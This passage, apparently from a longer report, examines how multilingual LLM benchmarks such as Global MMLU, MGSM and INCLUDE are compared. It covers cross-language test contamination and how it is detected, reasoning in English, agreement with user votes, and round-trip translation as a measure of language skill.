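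Two other sources publish figures that look similar. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* uses the smaller, 400-item version of Global MMLU, in which half the items are culturally sensitive. Interfaze's *Multilingual Q&A* is a leaderboard with the company's own model at the top. It uses MMMLU, which LLM Stats' *MMMLU* describes as OpenAI's professionally translated version of MMLU.

| | Anthropic | Artificial Analysis | Interfaze |
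|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Global MMLU | Global-MMLU-Lite | MMMLU |
| Languages | 42 | 16, including English | 14, not including English |
| Highest average | 94.0 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 93.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 90.9 (Interfaze) |
| Scores for single languages | No | Yes | Yes |

These averages cannot rank the three models, even though all three tests derive from the same English exam questions. The choice of languages alone could account for the 0.8-point gap between the first two. Interfaze's own model averages 92.2% in French, Portuguese, German, Spanish and Italian but 86.9% in Swahili and Yoruba. Leaving out Yoruba, where it scores lowest at 83.9%, would raise its overall average from 90.9% to 91.4%. The tests also differ in their translations, and Global-MMLU-Lite has a different mix of questions.

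Reasoning settings add to the problem. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 3 Flash at 92.7% without reasoning on one page and at 91% with reasoning on another. On MT-AIME2024 and INCLUDE, however, Skorobogat and colleagues found that the thinking versions of three families of open models did much better than the non-thinking versions. A score reported without its reasoning setting is therefore hard to interpret, and the direction of the error is not always predictable.

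The top two models on Global-MMLU-Lite are also close, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leading Gemini 3 Flash by half a point. If Artificial Analysis ran all 400 questions once in each of the 16 languages, and results correlated across languages as they did on MGSM, each average would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The averages alone don't show which model is better, though comparing the two models' results question by question might.

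Artificial Analysis provides some of what the system card lacks. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, includes prompt templates and the pattern its program uses to extract multiple-choice answers. It also lists English separately, so a reader can estimate the gap between English and other languages, which Anthropic's published averages don't allow. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 95 in English and averages 92 across all 16 languages, including English, so its average in the other 15 is about 91.8 and the gap is about 3.2 points. Rounding alone means that the true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 4 points.

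## Whether scores reflect skill in the language or skill in English

Suppose that model A solves 80% of a set of Thai mathematics problems and model B solves 70%, that the translations and marking are sound, and that chance cannot explain the difference. Model A may understand Thai better. It may instead be better at mathematics, and work in English once it has read the problem. Or it may have trained on the English originals and remember some of the answers.

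The Thai scores fit all three explanations, but other scores can help distinguish them. If A only understands Thai better, the two models should do about equally well on the same problems in English. If A is better at mathematics or has memorized the problems, it should lead in English too. A lead that comes from memorization should shrink on new problems of the same kind.

### Reasoning in English

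Skorobogat and colleagues found that models answering MT-AIME2024 and INCLUDE questions almost always wrote their reasoning in English, even when they gave the final answer in the language of the question. One Qwen3 model made mostly errors of logic or calculation on MT-AIME2024, but on INCLUDE it failed mainly because it lacked knowledge. Missing or wrong facts accounted for more than 96% of its errors there in Bengali and Chinese. Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure reasoning and factual recall, not command of the languages.

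Some models, however, reason in English for some languages but not others. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 models 70 competition problems in 11 languages. Both models reasoned in English on almost all the Spanish, French and Arabic problems, but in Chinese on the Chinese ones. On the Russian problems, the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned in Russian 99% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 35% of the time.

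The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on worked solutions in six languages. They trained two further versions from this fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards. They rewarded one version only for correct answers, and the other also for reasoning in the requested language. The table gives averages over Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

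| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct answers | Reasoning in the requested language | Correct, complete and in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned in six languages | 61.4% | 99.4% | 60.2% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
| Then rewarded for language as well | 60.1% | 99.8% | 60.0% |

The drop from 76.2% to 61.4% probably isn't due to giving up English, because fine-tuning on English solutions alone lowered the model's English accuracy about as much as the six-language mix did. The last two rows allow a better comparison. Both versions started from the same model, and their accuracy differs by less than half a point, even though one went back to writing its solutions in English. A test that checks only the final answer would give them nearly the same score, although a reader who knows only French could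 rarely follow the solutions from the version that went back to English. This result comes from one small model in five languages with plenty of digital text, so it may not hold for Swahili.

A model that reasons in English still has to understand the question. Saji and colleagues traced a much larger share of wrong answers to the model mistranslating the question in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A low score in Swahili can therefore reflect a weak command of Swahili, even if the model reasons entirely in English. In French or Spanish, a difference between two strong models is more likely to reflect mathematical skill.

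### How contamination crosses languages

A model is contaminated if it has trained on the items of a test, even in another language, because it can learn which answer belongs to a question without memorizing the exact words. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* by training two models on translated test items and testing them on the English originals. The table shows the English scores of Llama 3 8B.

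| Test items in the training data | MMLU | MathQA | ARC, hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| English originals | 98.0 | 97.8 | 91.6 |
| Spanish translations | 80.6 | 94.0 | 73.3 |
| German translations | 65.3 | 88.2 | 61.2 |
| Chinese translations | 71.1 | 86.6 | 56.2 |
| Korean translations | 68.1 | 81.7 | 46.2 |

The effect was large for MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, and inconsistent for ARC, possibly because of poor translations. Yao and colleagues report that European languages carried over to English more strongly than Asian ones, though German had little effect on this model's MMLU score.

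For multilingual benchmarks, the more common risk is the reverse, that English items in the training data raise scores on translated test items. Suppose a clean model scores 64% in English and 58% in Spanish. Training on the English items raises its English score to 98%, and half of that gain carries over to Spanish, about the share in the table's Spanish row. Its Spanish score rises to 75%, above that of another clean model that scores 70%. But the gap between its English and Spanish scores grows from 6 to 23 points, so it ranks higher in Spanish while appearing less multilingual.

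The usual detection methods look for signs that a model has memorized a particular text, so they can miss test items it saw in translation. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on English data, with and without Arabic translations of MMLU test items. With all the Arabic items included, the models' English MMLU scores were 3 to 11 points higher. Part of this gain may have come from the additional training, because the study did not hold the amount of data constant. One detector, which looks for unusually confident predictions of the English wording, did no better than chance. On XQuAD, three models improved, but Mistral 7B fell from 0.302 to 0.114.

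Abbas and colleagues propose measuring instead how often a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. For Gemma 3 1B, that share rose from 27% to 85% after training on the Arabic items. But the model answered only 28% of the English questions correctly, so many of the matching answers were probably wrong. A model that always picks the same letter would also give the same answer in every language.

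Yao and colleagues suggest replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. If the question is about the capital of Norway, the options might be Oslo, photosynthesis, 1789 and a hexagon. This makes the item easier for a model that understands the question. A contaminated model may have learned all four as correct answers, so it improves less or even does worse.

### Recent tests for contamination

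In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) applied two detection methods to seven open models. In the first, STAMP, a language model writes nine paraphrases of each item, and the researchers check whether the tested model does significantly better on the original wording. The second is a quiz in which the tested model must pick the original wording from a set that includes altered versions, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

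| Test | Released | Model–language pairs with signs of exposure (STAMP) | Original wording recognized (quiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 2019 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM | 2022 | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM | 2024 | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| INCLUDE | 2024 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU | 2024 | 0.0% | 21.7% |

The older tests show much stronger signs of exposure. At STAMP's threshold of 0.05, about 5% of pairs should show such signs by chance, so the rates for the last three tests are not evidence of contamination. But STAMP compares two wordings in the same language. A model that knows an MMLU answer from the English original could do equally well on both wordings of the translation, so the 1.7% for Global MMLU does not rule out exposure to the English items.

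In the quiz, models recognized 44.0% of the English MGSM items and 29.6% of those in other languages. The gap would fit models having mostly seen the English version, but the quiz may also work less well in other languages. GPT-4.1 wrote the altered versions, and in some languages they were so close to the original that hardly any model could have told them apart. Changing the test's name also changed one model's recognition rate by 23 points when Uppadhyay and colleagues presented the same 100 English problems as MGSM and as AfriMGSM.

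Estimates of contamination for FLORES, the source of Belebele's passages, also depend on the detection method. Earlier studies found signs of contamination in all seven models they tested, while STAMP found them in only 1.2% of model–language pairs. BLOOMZ was certainly trained on FLORES. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) found that this raised its scores even for translation directions it had not been trained on, because it had memorized the target texts. The evidence from *Cultivar* (2026), a set of FLORES sentences adapted to local settings, is less clear. Two models scored more than 8 points lower on the adapted sentences than on FLORES in BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, while most others changed by less than 2 points. The two models did not reproduce FLORES wording unusually often, so they may have adapted to its style without memorizing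 it, or they may handle local content badly.

Developers know their training data, so they could report more about contamination than outsiders can. But Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 20 included no contamination analysis.

### Agreement with users' votes

Comparing a test's ranking of models with users' preferences is one way to find out what the test measures. Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of eight multilingual tests and compared each ranking with Chatbot Arena's ranking from December 2024. The table shows Spearman's rho for six of the tests.

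| Test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.711 |
| ARC, machine-translated | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| Global MMLU | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| MMLU, machine-translated | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| XNLI | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.410 | 0.483 | 0.588 |
| XQuAD | 0.110 | not tested | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.154 |

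The science and mathematics tests, ARC and MGSM, agree best with the votes. Wu and colleagues think this is because reasoning depends little on language and suffers less from translation. For Chinese, they also used CMMLU, a set of questions from Chinese exams. It reached 0.682, compared with 0.473 and 0.487 for the two translations of MMLU. They conclude that translated tests are not enough and localized ones are crucial.

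These rank correlations do not adjust for the models' general strength. Suppose that MGSM scores and votes each correlate at 0.9 with general strength and have nothing else in common. They would still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about the level in the table. In a sample of prompts from Chatbot Arena and a similar collection, Wu and colleagues found that writing tasks made up 30% to 45% of prompts in each of six languages, and mathematics only 3% to 7%. With so few mathematics requests, shared subject matter can hardly explain why MGSM agrees with the votes, which also points to general strength.

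The models' general strength alone does not explain CMMLU's advantage over translated MMLU, because the same models were tested on both. Translation is not clearly the cause either. The Chinese version of ARC is machine-translated, yet its correlation of 0.818 is well above that of the native CMMLU. CMMLU also covers different subjects from MMLU, and it is only one test in one language.

The choice between a translated and a native test can still greatly affect particular models' scores. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, tested six models on 228 items from OpenAI's Chinese translation of MMLU and on the Chinese part of INCLUDE. Qwen-Max scored 72.7% on the translated items and 85.1% on the native ones, while GPT-4o scored 78.4% and 78.2%. Qwen-Max therefore trailed GPT-4o by about 6 points on the translated items but led by about 7 on the native ones. DeepSeek's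 model also scored 7.8 points higher on the native test, but GLM-4.5, another Chinese model, scored 4 points lower. The two tests contain different questions, so Qwen-Max's lead on the native items could reflect knowledge of China or exposure to its exams rather than a better command of Chinese.

### Six configurations of similar strength

Skorobogat and colleagues tried to control for general strength by comparing only models of about the same level. They tested Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, each with and without thinking, and compared their scores on MT-AIME2024 and INCLUDE with their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Rho with the ratings was −0.09 for MT-AIME2024 and −0.26 for INCLUDE. Both tests correlated much more strongly with English tests of similar skills. The correlation was 0.94 between MT-AIME2024 and the 2025 AIME in English, and 0.83 between INCLUDE and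 MMLU-Pro, a harder English test based on MMLU.

All these correlations rest on six configurations. If $d_i$ is the difference between a configuration's two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d_i^2}{35} \quad \text{for } n = 6$$

With six models, a rho of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbors, and a rho of −0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The six models are three closely related pairs, so the result mostly reflects the effect of switching thinking on. Accuracy on MT-AIME2024 then rises by more than 20 points, while users' ratings stay about the same or fall. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small number of models. They present the correlations as a contrast in direction, supported by their analysis of errors and reasoning, and not as tests in their own right.

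Their result fits the objection to Wu and colleagues' high correlations. Mathematics scores and votes rise together among 30 models of mixed strength, but the link seems to disappear among models of similar strength. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different mathematics tests and models.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of language skill. A user may prefer a reply for its tone, length or layout, and may not notice a factual error in it. A reasoning test also does not need to predict votes. A model that solves more AIME problems posed in Thai is the better choice for a Thai student preparing for a mathematics competition, even if users do not prefer the emails it writes. The weak correlations are a reason not to treat MT-AIME2024 as a measure of general usefulness in a language, but they do not make it a bad test of mathematics.

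### Translation as a test of language skill

Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation as an alternative. A model translates an English passage into another language and back, and a second model compares the two English texts. This requires no reference translation, and the second model does not need to know the other language. Each error deducts 1, 5 or 25 points depending on its severity, and a translation passes if it scores at least 80. In the seven languages for which they compared results with LMArena, including Chinese, German and Spanish, pass rates correlated with users' ratings (rho = 0.94), again across the six configurations.

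Their full benchmark, Lost in Translation, is harder. It sends 200 texts through eight chains of four languages each before the return to English.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without thinking | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without thinking | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without thinking | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.0% |

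These differences are far larger than those on most multiple-choice tests, but they are hard to attribute to a particular language. One translation chain runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani, and a failure in Guarani alone is enough to spoil the result. A round trip can also hide errors, as any back-translation can. The comparison with users' ratings covered only widely used languages, so it is not evidence that the method predicts the preferences of Quechua or Amharic speakers.

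Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (January 2026) that translation quality also predicts scores on ordinary tests. They had 14 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters translate from English, rated the translations with seven metrics, and compared the ratings with scores on nine benchmarks. For Phi-4, their main example, the median correlation with xCOMET ratings was 0.91. Over all metrics, the median was 0.83 for Belebele, but only 0.72 for MGSM and 0.62 for INCLUDE.

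This seems to conflict with the finding by Skorobogat and colleagues that INCLUDE and a mathematics test hardly reflect language skill. Both results can hold, because Issaka and colleagues calculated each correlation across languages within one model, while Skorobogat and colleagues compared models. A model's command of German and of Wolof can differ enormously, and its task scores then differ too. Two leading models may handle German about equally well, in which case a difference between their German scores comes mainly from reasoning or knowledge. A test can therefore show which languages a model is weak in, yet be a poor guide to which of two strong models knows German better.

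The weaker results for MGSM and INCLUDE also have other possible causes. Issaka and colleagues ran MGSM without reasoning steps, so many problems may have been too hard in any language, and INCLUDE has different questions in each language. Some of the high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because Belebele's passages come from FLORES, one of the three collections the models translated, and some correlations with another collection are calculated from as few as three languages. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation only as a first check, before paying for full tests, to find the languages in which a model is likely to fail.
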